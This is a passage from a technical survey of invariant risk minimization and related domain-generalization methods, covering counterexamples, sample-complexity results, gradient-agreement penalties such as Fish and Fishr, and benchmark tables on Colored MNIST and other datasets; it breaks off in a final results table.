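Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a corresponding theorem for nonlinear features because they were unable to define general position for this case and show that it almost always holds. They expected each domain's condition to remove one degree of freedom, so that enough different domains would leave only the invariant predictor. Their experiments often succeeded with two domains. They conjectured that in such problems the average of Y given the features can match in two domains only if the features are the causal ones.

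The model also has to be flexible enough to represent how Y depends on its causes. Suppose Y = X² and X is Gaussian with mean 0 and a different variance in each domain. X is the only cause of Y, but the best slope for a line through the origin is zero in every domain, so IRM with linear predictors gives X zero weight.

### Results on Colored MNIST

In classification, w multiplies the logit, the score that a network converts into a probability. Consider a classifier that uses only colour and assigns a probability of 85% to the label that the colour indicates. This confidence is right on average over the two training domains, but it is too high for the domain where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time and too low for the domain where it agrees 90% of the time. The derivatives are therefore about +0.087 and −0.087. A classifier that uses only shape, with a confidence of 75%, has derivatives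 of zero. However, the penalty on the colour classifier is small and its cross-entropy loss is lower, so the shape classifier has the lower IRMv1 objective only when λ exceeds about 19.

The table combines the original results of Arjovsky and colleagues with those of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which kept their training settings and replaced only the penalty.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
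|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

All three penalties that go beyond mixtures of the training domains lower training accuracy but raise accuracy on the test domain by far more. Their results are too close to rank, since the standard deviation between runs was 2.5 points for IRM. But the settings were tuned on the test domain, so the results show what the penalties can achieve with suitable settings, which a user without test data would have to find some other way.

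IRM's test accuracy is about six points below that of the greyscale network. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often label 1 occurred at each value of the network's output. The curves for the domains were closer together than under ERM but separated at extreme outputs. They suspect that too few images produce such outputs for the penalty to detect the difference.

IRM did less well in a later test by Jalaldoust and colleagues, who searched for the worst domain consistent with the training data and with a causal diagram in which only the way images get their colours may change. In that domain, the error was about 95% for ERM, 90% for group DRO and 65% for IRM, all worse than random guessing, compared with 25% for a greyscale classifier.

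The accuracies in the table allow a rough check of the errors that Jalaldoust and colleagues found. If colour depends only on the label, a classifier's accuracy changes linearly with the share of images whose colour agrees with the label. Extending that line to a share of zero gives errors of about 92% for ERM, 87% for group DRO and 34% for IRM. The ERM and group DRO figures are close to theirs, but the IRM figure is far lower. Their IRM network probably relied on colour much more than the original one did, which suggests that the method's success depends heavily on how the network is trained.

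### Covariate shift and unequal noise

IRM has no advantage over ERM when domains differ only by covariate shift. If P(Y|X) is the same in every domain, the optimal predictor from the full input is already invariant, and ERM targets that same predictor. This applies even to the cow and camel images that Arjovsky and colleagues used to motivate IRM. They acknowledge that ERM has a good chance of success when people label images the same way in every domain.

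*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tested mixtures of the two kinds of shift by adding covariate shift to Colored MNIST. In each of three variants, the training domains still differed in the relation between colour and label, but they also differed in one other proportion: that of digits below 5, of particular digits within each class, or of two versions of each colour. In the most extreme setting, the two domains had no inputs in common. With the original training settings, V-REx was significantly more accurate than IRM in all three variants.

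IRM can fail in the extreme case where no image could come from both domains. A flexible network can then identify the domain from the image and give colour exactly the right weight in each. Its predictions are optimal in both domains, so the IRM penalty is zero even though the network uses colour. V-REx still penalises the network because colour is more informative in one domain than in the other, which makes the risks differ.

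To rule out poor settings as the cause, the researchers tried 340 random combinations for each level of shift. Under strong shift, no combination made IRM better than random guessing. V-REx was better than random guessing in 4.4% of runs with unequal classes, 23.7% with unequal digits and 2.0% with unequal colours.

Arjovsky and colleagues extended the linear example to ten causes and ten effects of Y. Some versions added a hidden common cause or mixed all the inputs together. With three training domains, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions. Invariant causal prediction rejected most inputs as causes, so its errors were small for the weights on the effects but large for the weights on the causes.

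*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* repeated these tasks with V-REx, which did badly when the noise in Y varied. When the inputs were also mixed together, the mean squared error on the causal weights was 0.04 for IRM and 7.76 for V-REx. IRM does better because extra noise in Y does not change the average of Y given its causes, which is all that IRM compares.

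## When the IRM penalty is satisfied without invariance

In the linear example, every linear rule that uses the spurious feature has a positive IRMv1 penalty, but in other problems such rules can have a penalty of zero and still fail in a new domain.

### A failure with two binary inputs

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two binary inputs. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input is a copy of Y whose sign is flipped with a set probability, α for X1 (shape) and β for X2 (colour). Only β changes between domains. In the main counterexample, α is 0.1, the training domains have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, and the test domain has β = 0.9. The loss is squared error and the data are unlimited.

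Consider rules of the form w₁X1 + w₂X2, and write a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. The IRMv1 derivative is zero when

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b.

This has to hold for both training values of b, 0.6 and 0.5. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂. If w₂ is zero, w₁ must be 0 or a, which gives "always predict 0" and 0.8·X1. If w₂ is not zero, then

w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625, w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)) = ±0.331.

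These two extra rules use colour, yet their penalty is zero in every domain with α = 0.1. Kamath and colleagues credit this derivation to Léon Bottou. The table gives mean squared errors, which are twice the losses in the paper.

| Rule | β = 0.2 (training) | β = 0.25 (training) | β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 0.692·X1 + 0.246·X2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ: 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
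| IRM: 0.8·X1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Always predict 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ERM figure for the test domain follows from the predictor that Kamath and colleagues report. The loss they report beside it would imply 0.56 instead.

Raising λ too far increases the reliance on colour, because with a very large λ IRMv1 selects the zero-penalty rule with the lowest training risk, and that rule relies on colour even more than ERM does. Adding training domains does not help either, because the derivative is linear in β and any two domains already determine which rules have zero penalty. The colour rule still has the lowest training risk as long as β averages less than about 0.29.

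The extra rule satisfies the IRMv1 penalty because the classifier is a scalar. The rule outputs ±0.956 when shape and colour agree and ±0.294 when they disagree. In the domain with β = 0.2, the average of Y is 0.946 where the output is 0.956, and 0.385 where the output is 0.294. One output is too high and the other too low, and the two errors cancel in the derivative with respect to a common scale factor. A classifier that could change each output separately would correct both, but it would need different corrections in the domain with β = 0.25, where the averages are 0.929 and 0.5. The original IRM problem allows any classifier, so the rule does not satisfy its constraint. A linear classifier with more weights would not help, because exactly the same predictors would satisfy the constraint as with the scalar one.

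The failure in this example affects only confidence. Every rule in the table except "always predict 0" gives shape more weight than colour, so these rules all predict the same labels and have a 10% error rate in every domain. The extra rules cannot give colour more weight than shape, because that would require a to exceed 1. They exist only if α is below 0.146 or above 0.854. Colored MNIST has α = 0.25, where IRMv1 and IRM give the same answer. The failure appears when shape is more reliable than in that benchmark. With the logistic loss, a similar failure occurs for α below 0.077.

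Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on coloured digits, using squared error and 100 random combinations of settings. With the original proportions, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM. With the counterexample's proportions, the two losses were about equal, although the theory predicts a higher loss for IRMv1. The predicted disadvantage became clearer when they gave the network separate branches for shape and colour.

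### Choosing between two invariant predictors

Another example from Kamath and colleagues shows that the original IRM problem can also give the wrong answer. X1 and X2 each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every domain, the average of Y is 0.3·X1 given X1, and 0.3·X2 given X2, so each input supports an invariant predictor, but no invariant predictor uses both. The distribution of X1 is fixed, while X2 is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3.

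The mean squared error is 0.94 for the rule 0.3·X1 and 0.94 + 0.18θ for the rule 0.3·X2. If θ is negative in all the training domains, IRM selects the rule 0.3·X2. As θ approaches 1/3, X2 is almost always 0, and the error of this rule approaches that of always predicting 0.

The training domains are enough to identify the invariant predictors here, but choosing between them by training risk selects the wrong one. A stricter condition, that Y and the features have the same joint distribution in every domain, would select X1. Kamath and colleagues consider it too strict for general use, because no features can meet it when label frequencies differ between domains.

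### Fewer domains than spurious features

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines how many domains IRM needs in classification. In its model, the label Y is 1 or −1. The invariant features are Gaussian with mean Yμ_c, and their distribution given Y is the same in every domain. The d_e spurious features are Gaussian with mean Yμ_e and variance σ_e², where μ_e and σ_e² vary by domain. The learner has unlimited data but observes only an invertible function of these features.

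For linear functions and m training domains, they prove two results:

- If m > d_e, then apart from degenerate cases, every linear solution that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features.
- If m ≤ d_e and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent, some solution that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint exactly and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor.

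The proof of the second result uses a combination of spurious features whose ratio of mean to variance is the same in every domain. The best classifier on a Gaussian feature depends only on this ratio, so one classifier is optimal in every domain. If there are no more domains than spurious features, there are enough free weights to make the ratios equal.

A small case shows the effect. Suppose there are two spurious features with variance 1, and their means are (2, 1) times Y in one training domain and (1, 2) times Y in the other. Their sum has mean 3Y and variance 2 in both domains. Add one invariant feature with mean Y and variance 1, and let the two labels be equally common. The best classifier on the invariant feature and the sum takes the sign of

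2 · (invariant feature) + 3 · (sum).

This classifier is 99.0% accurate in both training domains, compared with 84.1% for one that uses only the invariant feature. If the spurious means change to (−2, −1) times Y, its accuracy drops to 6.8%. Logistic regression on the pooled data gives the same classifier, so IRM has no advantage over ERM. V-REx and matching within classes do not help either, because the sum of the spurious features has the same distribution given Y in both training domains. A third training domain with spurious means of (1, 1) times Y would rule out the sum, because its mean there would be 2Y.

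Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if the spurious combination separates the labels well enough, a classifier that uses only spurious features also satisfies the constraint and beats the best invariant predictor. In the small case, the sum alone predicts the label correctly 98.3% of the time.

In the small case, three domains are enough by their count, whereas the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than five. Even the lower count is hard to meet for photographs, which probably have many more spurious features than the three or four domains in common benchmarks. The number of domains needed, though, depends on the number of independent ways in which the spurious features vary. In Colored MNIST only the reliability of colour varies, which may be why two domains were enough.

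### Test domains far from the training domains

Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor for the nonlinear case that contradicts an expectation in earlier work. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected that enough different domains would leave only the invariant predictor. In the simplified version, all spurious features have variance 1.

1. Around each training mean μ_e and its opposite −μ_e, draw a ball of radius √(k·d_e), where k is greater than 1. In high dimensions, most Gaussian points lie about √d_e from their mean, so the balls contain nearly all the training data.
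2. Inside the balls, output the invariant features and replace the spurious ones with zeros. Outside the balls, output all the features.
3. Apply the final classifier that ERM would choose for the full set of features.

Inside the balls, this predictor is identical to the best invariant predictor. Outside them, it is identical to ERM. The share of training data outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_e · min(k − 1, (k − 1)²)/8),

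and the IRM penalty shrinks in proportion to p². Now suppose that the mean in a test domain is at least (√k + δ)√d_e away from every μ_e and −μ_e. The predictor then agrees with ERM on all but a share

q = 2m·exp(−δ²)/(√π·δ)

of the test data. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed, and ERM's classifier was reasonably good in each training domain, the error rate exceeds 97.5% − q.

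With 100 spurious features, four training domains, k = 2 and δ = 2, at most four in a million training examples lie outside the balls. In a test domain whose mean is at least 34 units from the training means, the predictor acts like ERM on about 96% of the data.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that its penalty is close to zero. It does not show that gradient descent would find this predictor; training would have to produce a network that detects unfamiliar inputs and starts using spurious features on them. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to V-REx and similar penalties, which are also computed only on training data. The theorem does not cover Colored MNIST, because digits of both colours occur in training and only their proportions change in the test domain.

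### Networks that fit every training example

A large network can also satisfy the penalty by memorising its training data. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove a bound on the penalty in terms of the training risk. Consider the risk R_e(w·f) as a function of the scale factor w, and suppose that its slope changes by at most L for each unit change in w. If the risks cannot be negative and add up to at most δ over the training domains, then

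(∂R_e(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)² ≤ 2Lδ in every domain.

A domain with low risk must also have a small IRM penalty, because a steep slope would leave room to lower the risk further. Suppose the risk has slope v at w = 1 and its second derivative in w is at most L. Moving w downhill by |v|/L then lowers the risk by at least v²/(2L). The risk cannot fall below zero, so v²/(2L) cannot exceed the current risk, and the penalty v² is at most 2L times that risk. For squared error and predictions close to 1 or −1, L is about 2, so a total risk of 0.001 limits each domain's penalty to about 0.004, whatever features the network uses.

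When the training risk is zero, the penalty is also zero and gives no training signal, as with V-REx and group DRO. Even without full memorisation, a spurious feature that predicts almost perfectly in all the training domains gives a low risk and therefore, by the bound, a low penalty.

Yoshida and Slavakis trained the image network ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST. Over the last 50 passes through the data, the IRMv1 penalty was close to zero, while test accuracy stayed lower than with their modified penalties. IRMv1 still reached 64.7% on the test domain, against 30.9% for ERM, so the penalty had been useful at some point in training even though it ended near zero.

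### How much data IRM needs

The objections so far apply even with unlimited data. With finite data, random variation between samples makes exact invariance almost impossible. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit domains that have α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Changing these probabilities by at most 0.005, as sampling might, leaves "always predict 0" as the only solution that satisfies the IRMv1 constraint exactly. For small λ, the IRMv1 solution hardly changes, but as λ increases it switches abruptly to always predicting 0.

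Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, therefore allow the penalty a slack of ε and calculate how many examples are enough. They start with covariate shift, where ERM and IRM aim for the same predictor. Let |H| be the number of candidate predictors, including the right one, and let B and B′ be bounds on the loss and its derivative. To come within ν of the lowest risk with probability 1 − δ, it is enough for ERM to have

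(8B²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ)

examples. For IRM, the corresponding number is the larger of

(8B²/ν²) · log(4|H|/δ) and (16B′⁴/ε²) · log(2/δ).

The second term does not depend on |H|, so the first term dominates for large model classes. With a million candidate models and δ = 0.05, IRM needs about 4% more examples than ERM, with no benefit.

IRM can do better when the inputs include effects of Y, or when a hidden variable affects both Y and the inputs. ERM then converges to a predictor that uses spurious features, however much data it has. For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that

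(16B′⁴/ε²) · log(2|H|/δ)

examples are enough to bring the squared distance between IRM's coefficients and the right ones down to ε. Halving the distance takes sixteen times as much data. They later corrected an error in the proof, which they say leaves their main findings unchanged.

This guarantee is consistent with the counterexamples because its assumptions exclude them. It requires equal noise in Y in all domains, a set of candidates that contains the right predictor but not "always predict 0", and a strong form of the general-position condition of Arjovsky and colleagues. The two-bit domains do not fit the linear model, in which Y is a linear function of its causes plus independent noise. For polynomial models of degree p with n inputs, the required number of domains grows like n^p, so a quadratic model with ten inputs could require about a hundred domains.

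Ahuja and colleagues tested these predictions on four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. In the covariate-shift version, where they created the correlation by selecting images according to colour, neither IRM nor ERM was consistently better. IRM had lower test errors in the other three versions, where colour depended on the label, a hidden variable, or both. When colour depended only on the hidden variable, IRM's error was 45%, hardly better than guessing, while ERM's was 70%.

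### Penalising excess risk

Several repairs replace the IRMv1 penalty. The one in Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, uses the Gram matrix of the features, G = E[g gᵀ]. For squared error, with w_e as the optimal classifier in domain e, the penalty is

(w − w_e)ᵀ G (w − w_e) = R_e(w) − R_e(w_e).

The IRMv2 penalty equals the amount by which domain e could reduce its risk by using its own classifier. Rescaling the features and the classifier in opposite directions can shrink the violation of the normal equations, but it leaves this penalty unchanged. IRMv2 also refits the classifier w on the pooled data for each choice of features, whereas IRMv1 fixes w at 1.

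In the linear example, shrinking the spurious feature X2 does not reduce the excess risk unless the feature is removed completely. If the features are X1 and c·X2, refitting the classifier gives pooled least squares for every nonzero c, so the total excess risk over the two domains stays at 0.0135. "Predict X1" has a lower objective than pooled least squares only when λ exceeds about 2,080.

Khezeli and colleagues prove that their approach recovers an invariant predictor in the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues if there are more domains than spurious features and some further conditions hold. This matches the earlier threshold. In the nonlinear construction, they show that G is ill-conditioned, meaning that its largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest. That does not prove that the new penalty would reject the construction, because the spurious features are zero inside the balls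 and can add to the excess risk only through the few training examples outside.

The experiments give little support for the change. In a synthetic task modelled on the cow and camel problem, IRMv2 had test errors of 45%, 35% and 23% in three domains, against 47%, 52% and 47% for IRMv1. But ERM trained on data without the spurious correlation had errors of 42%, 50% and 42%, so ignoring the spurious features cannot explain the whole gain. IRMv1 did better than IRMv2 on Colored MNIST with the colours reversed. With settings chosen on test data, accuracy was 12.4% for ERM, 63.3% for IRMv1 and 20.9% for IRMv2.

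### Extrapolating the penalty, and other repairs

Yoshida and Slavakis apply the idea behind MM-REx and V-REx to the IRMv1 penalty. Extrapolation needs a quantity that is linear in the data distribution, so they square the derivative for each example before averaging:

J_e(f) = E[(∂ℓ(w·f(X), Y)/∂w at w = 1)²].

One version, mm-IRMv1, takes the largest weighted sum of the J_e over the domain weights that MM-REx allows. The other, v-IRMv1, adds the sum of the J_e to their variance across domains. Both are meant to imitate more varied training domains without generating new data.

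With the square inside the average, the penalty is no longer zero for an invariant predictor when Y is noisy, because the predictor's derivatives average to zero but are not zero on single examples. In the linear example, J_e for "predict X1" is 400 in one training domain and 1,600 in the other. For the spurious rule 30/31 · X2, it is only 76 and 151. The spurious rule also has a lower risk, so it scores better than "predict X1" under both versions at every λ.

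Yoshida and Slavakis simulate domains that have the same noise variance in Y but differ in a parameter that sets the spread of the causes and the noise in the spurious inputs. With parameter values of 0.2 and 1, mm-IRMv1 reduced the mean squared error of the causal weights from 0.80 to 0.22, and that of the spurious weights from 0.46 to 0.21. With the more similar values 0.2 and 0.6, the error of the causal weights fell only from 1.42 to 1.01. Setting all the causal weights to zero would give an error of 1.

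Yoshida and Slavakis also compared two repairs by other researchers. Bayesian IRM uses Bayesian inference to encourage invariance in posterior distributions, which is meant to reduce overfitting. BLOC-IRM simplifies the inner minimisation in the IRM problem instead of replacing it with a penalty. The table includes v-IRMv1 because it was the more reliable version on images. Colored FashionMNIST replaces the digits with items of clothing, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs.

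| Test accuracy | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 56.7% |
| Bayesian IRM with the v penalty | 69.0% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 56.6% |
| BLOC-IRM | 67.2% | 67.3% | 71.3% | 51.2% |

The repairs add at most about four points to IRMv1 on the two coloured datasets, where IRMv1 already beats ERM by more than 30 points. None of the methods beats ERM on PACS, and the gains on VLCS are less than one point.

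Their comparison leaves out four other repairs they describe. The information bottleneck version limits how much information the features carry, which helps only if the limit removes the spurious features. The game formulation looks for a Nash equilibrium between the domains, where no domain can lower its own loss by changing its strategy alone. Pareto IRM looks for solutions where none of the ERM loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty can fall without another rising. It addresses the choice of penalty weights, but a memorising network brings all three close to zero. Pruning targets memorisation by removing parts of a large network until it can no longer fit every training example.

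## Agreement between the gradients of different domains

The IRMv1 penalty depends on one derivative in each domain, so a network with millions of parameters can satisfy it in many ways. Another family of methods compares the domains' gradients with respect to the parameters themselves. Write θ for the parameters and

g_e = ∇_θ R_e(θ)

for the gradient of the risk in domain e. If two domains' gradients point in similar directions, a small training step that lowers the risk in one domain also lowers it in the other. If they point in opposite directions, the step helps one domain at the expense of the other, which suggests that the model is learning something particular to a domain. ERM follows the average gradient, where such conflicts can cancel out.

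The linear example has two parameters, a₁ and a₂, so each gradient is a pair of numbers. The last column gives the variance of the gradients, which is their average squared distance from the mean gradient.

| Rule | Gradient at s = 10 | Gradient at s = 20 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | (0, 0.625) | (0, −0.625) | 0.39 |
| Predict X2 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Predict X1 | (0, −20) | (0, −40) | 100 |

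At the pooled least-squares solution, the average gradient is zero, so ERM stops there, even though a smaller weight on X2 would reduce the loss in the first domain and a larger one would reduce it in the second.

IRMv1 requires a zero derivative at the fixed final classifier in every domain. Gradient agreement allows nonzero gradients but requires the gradient with respect to all the parameters to be the same in every domain. "Predict X1" meets the IRMv1 condition but not gradient agreement, and the reverse is true of "predict X2".

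### Penalising the variance of domain gradients

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, add the variance of the gradients to the training loss. With ḡ as the mean gradient over m domains, they minimise

average of R_e(θ − αḡ) + λ · (1/m) Σ ‖g_e − ḡ‖².

The first term measures risk after one further gradient step of size α. The penalty is derived from a theory of invariant predictors that also covers nonlinear models, unlike the linear results for IRM.

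In this theory, a feature h(X) is invariant if P(Y|h(X)) is the same in every possible domain. The main assumption, the controllability condition, is that every possible domain has a modified version, also possible, in which the full input gives no more information about Y than h(X) does. Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that under this condition, predicting the average of Y given h(X) minimises the worst-case risk over all possible domains. For example, in a photograph of a dog on grass, h could be the animal's appearance. A photographer could reproduce the light and wind in a studio with a plain background. In the studio, no predictor can do better than the best one based on appearance, and that predictor does equally well on the grass. Any other predictor therefore has a worst-case risk at least as high.

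A second theorem describes how to find such a feature. It assumes that some invariant feature meets the controllability condition and that all invariant features are functions of a single one, h₀. Under these assumptions, h₀ has the most information about Y of all invariant features, and the predictor based on it, called the maximal invariant predictor, has the lowest worst-case risk. The second assumption excludes Kamath and colleagues' example, in which X1 and X2 each support an invariant predictor but no invariant predictor uses both.

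Both theorems concern invariance over all possible domains, and neither involves gradients. Koyama and Yamaguchi connect the theorems to the penalty by approximating each domain's own predictor with one gradient step from θ, so that the differences between these predictors depend on the variance of the gradients. The theorems do not ensure that a low penalty in a few training domains leads to h₀.

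In Koyama and Yamaguchi's experiments, their method's worst-domain accuracy on Colored MNIST was 62.0%, against 59.2% for IRM and 17.2% for ERM. In a harder version, where a blue channel shows whether the label noise is 25% or 75% and shape alone is not enough, the figures were 59.4%, 43.0% and 17.6%. On a set of linear tests, however, the method's error was never more than 0.03 below ERM's. The method also needs large batches, because noise in each domain's estimated gradient adds to the measured variance. Koyama and Yamaguchi used the full dataset at every step and could not train a good predictor with smaller batches.

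### Fish

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, reward agreement in direction. They minimise

average of R_e(θ) − γ · average over pairs of domains of g_i · g_j.

The inner product g_i · g_j is positive when the gradients point in similar directions, but it also grows with their length. If the risk is θ² in both domains, the gradients agree everywhere and the best θ is 0. The inner product is then 4θ², so for γ above ¼ the objective falls without limit as θ moves away from 0. When Shi and colleagues optimised the objective directly, they divided out the lengths to keep the gradients from exploding.

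Direct optimisation also needs second derivatives, which are expensive for large networks. Their algorithm, Fish, avoids them:

1. Copy the current parameters.
2. Take one ordinary gradient step of size α on the copy for each domain in turn, in random order.
3. Move the original parameters part of the way towards the copy.

With two domains A and B, the first step moves the copy by −αg_A. At the new point, B's gradient is approximately g_B − αH_B g_A, where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of B's risk. Averaged over the two possible orders, the total movement is approximately

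−α(g_A + g_B) + (α²/2)(H_B g_A + H_A g_B).

The first term is an ERM step. The second bracket is exactly the gradient of g_A · g_B, so the movement also increases the inner product. Shi and colleagues prove that, once the ERM part is removed, the direction of the remaining movement approaches that of this gradient as α shrinks. The drawback is that the step size, instead of γ, determines the strength of the extra term.

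The researchers tested Fish on images of squares and ovals. Each training domain had its own two colours, one for each shape, and the test images had random colours. With 10 domains, Fish classified all test images correctly, while ERM scored 50%, no better than guessing. ERM reached 95% only with 40 or more domains. Fish also fell to 50% when they grouped the training examples at random instead of by domain, so its advantage came from the domain labels. On three of four real image datasets, random grouping lowered Fish's score by 0.9 to 2.1 points, and on the fourth it made no difference.

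### Fishr

Average gradients can agree while the examples behind them behave differently. Suppose the per-example gradients for one parameter are −1 and 1 in domain A, and −3 and 3 in domain B, in equal numbers. Both averages are zero, but the variances are 1 and 9. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, penalise such differences. If v_e lists the variance of the per-example gradients in domain e for each parameter, and v̄ is the mean of these lists over domains, they minimise

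average of R_e(θ) + λ · (1/m) Σ ‖v_e − v̄‖².

The penalty is related to V-REx. With the cross-entropy loss, the derivative for the final layer's bias is the predicted probability minus the label. The average square of this derivative is the mean squared error of the probabilities, so domains with equal values have equal errors.

Fishr also makes the curvature of the risk more similar across domains, because the gradient variance approximates the second derivatives near the end of training. Curvature determines how far the domains' risks diverge when the parameters change. If the risk has a curvature of 0.1 in domain A and 10 in domain B, a change that raises A's risk by 0.01 raises B's by 1. On Colored MNIST, the second derivatives and gradient variances of an ERM network were almost exactly proportional. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not fully justify the approximation,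 which requires the predicted probabilities to approach the true ones.

On Colored MNIST, with the training settings chosen for IRM, Fishr reached a test accuracy of 71.2%, against 67.2% for V-REx and 65.6% for IRM. Using only the gradients of the final classifier gave 69.5%. This version needs less computation and added less than 7% to training time on two image benchmarks. Using only the gradients of the earlier layers gave the highest test accuracy, 73.8%, but this network scored only 65.6% on the training domains and 70.0% on greyscale images. It did worst on the training domains, where colour usually agreed with the label, and best on the test domain, where colour usually disagreed, so it had probably learned to associate each colour with the opposite of its usual label in training.

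In the linear example, unequal noise causes the same problem for Fishr as for V-REx. The Fishr penalty is about 3.7 million for "predict X1" and 2,000 for the spurious rule, "predict X2". The spurious rule also has the lower risk, so its Fishr objective is lower at every λ.

### Masking parameters whose gradients disagree

Masking changes the training step instead of the loss. AND-mask, as *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes it, sets a component of a domain's gradient to zero if most other domains do not share its sign. With two domains, the update for parameter k is

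−η · ḡ_k if g_A and g_B have the same sign at k, and 0 otherwise,

where η is the step size. This prevents a large gradient in one domain from outvoting a smaller one in the other.

Masking can also stop training too early. In the linear example, training stops at any rule with a₂ between 10/11 and 20/21 and a₁ = 1 − a₂, because the derivative for a₁ is zero in both domains and the derivatives for a₂ have opposite signs. All these rules rely almost entirely on X2. Ramé and colleagues mention such dead zones as a weakness of AND-mask, along with its disregard for the size of the gradients.

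The mask also depends on how the inputs are represented. In the linear tests that Koyama and Yamaguchi ran with five training domains, AND-mask had errors of 0.00 and 0.01 on two problems. Mixing the same inputs with a matrix raised its errors to 0.46 and 0.50. After mixing, each parameter affects both stable and spurious features, so switching off individual parameters no longer separates them.

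### Are equal gradients the right condition?

The main objection to these methods is that equal gradients are neither necessary nor sufficient for an invariant predictor. In the linear example, the gradients are unequal for the invariant rule "predict X1" and equal for "predict X2", which is not invariant. For linear rules, the variance penalty is the same as in Bellot and van der Schaar's DIRM, so a large λ again leads to "predict X2". Koyama and Yamaguchi's extra gradient step does not help, because from that rule it changes only the weight on X2.

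The first failure also occurs beyond this example. With squared error, the derivative with respect to the weight on a spurious feature measures how much that feature could still improve the prediction. An invariant predictor does not use the feature, and the possible improvement differs between domains because the feature is spurious.

Koyama and Yamaguchi in effect reply with an extra gradient step. In the case they analyse, X1 and the noise in Y have variance 1 in every domain, and X2 is εY plus noise, where ε varies by domain. At the right rule, X1, the gradients are (0, −2) for ε = 1 and (0, 2) for ε = −1. The gradients are equal across domains only at the rule 2·X1, which has no lower risk than always predicting 0. But the gradient there is (2, 0) in every domain, so one further step of size ½ gives X1. This correction relies on X1 and the noise in Y having the same variance in all domains.

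*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* also defends gradient agreement, by proving that a strong form of causal invariance implies equal cross-entropy gradients across a particular family of domains. It does not show the converse, that equal gradients imply this invariance.

Shi and colleagues also object to the variance penalty because it can be zero for a model that relies on spurious features. This happens when the model is optimal in every training domain, since all its domain gradients are then zero. They argue that Fish avoids this because it favours aligned gradients over the ERM solution. However, the extra term in Fish is also zero where every gradient is exactly zero, so training that reaches such a point stays there. Fishr can still detect differences if individual examples have nonzero gradients, but not if the network fits every example perfectly.

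### A penalty on domain-sensitive parameters

Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSP-Reg*, measure how sensitive each parameter is in each domain by the average squared per-example gradient. They then compute

c_k = standard deviation of parameter k's sensitivity across domains / its mean,

and minimise

R(θ) + λ Σ c_k (∂R/∂θ_k)²,

where R is the pooled risk. Sensitivities of 1 and 3 in two domains, for example, give c_k = 0.5. They recalculate these weights every two passes through the data.

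The penalty squares the pooled gradient, so opposing gradients from different domains cancel before they are squared. In the linear example, the penalty is zero at the pooled least-squares solution. In practice, Han and colleagues use batches of 32 examples, and sampling noise keeps the squared gradient above zero. As a result, the penalty also discourages large per-example gradients in domain-sensitive parameters, which may explain part of its effect.

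On PACS, accuracy was 87.5% with the full method, 85.5% without the penalty and 85.8% with all weights equal, so most of the gain came from weighting the parameters. The comparison covers 19 other methods, including ERM, IRM, V-REx and Fish, but omits Fishr, the most similar method. The scores for Fish match those that Shi and colleagues published, so they are probably not from a new run. All the results for the new method come from its developers.

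### Aligning gradients in reasoning distillation

Distillation trains a small language model on the worked solutions of a larger one. The small model may learn a subject's vocabulary instead of the reasoning. To counter this, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, had GPT-4.5 rewrite each problem as four versions with the same logical structure, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science. Filtering left 39,000 groups of four. The small model was LLaMA-2-7B, with small trainable adapters added to its fixed weights.

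For each group, they compute the variance V_k of the four gradients at each weight and multiply the average gradient by

M_k = exp(−τV_k), with τ = 0.5.

A variance of 0 leaves the update unchanged, and a variance of 4 reduces it to 14%. This scaling is a gradual version of AND-mask. A final step converts the masked gradient into an update for the adapters.

The method had higher accuracy than all eight baselines on each of four reasoning benchmarks. The table shows results on ARB, a graduate-level benchmark. Training excluded ARB's law and biology questions, although the rewritten problems also covered those subjects.

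| Training method | Accuracy on ARB |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten problems | 65.1% |
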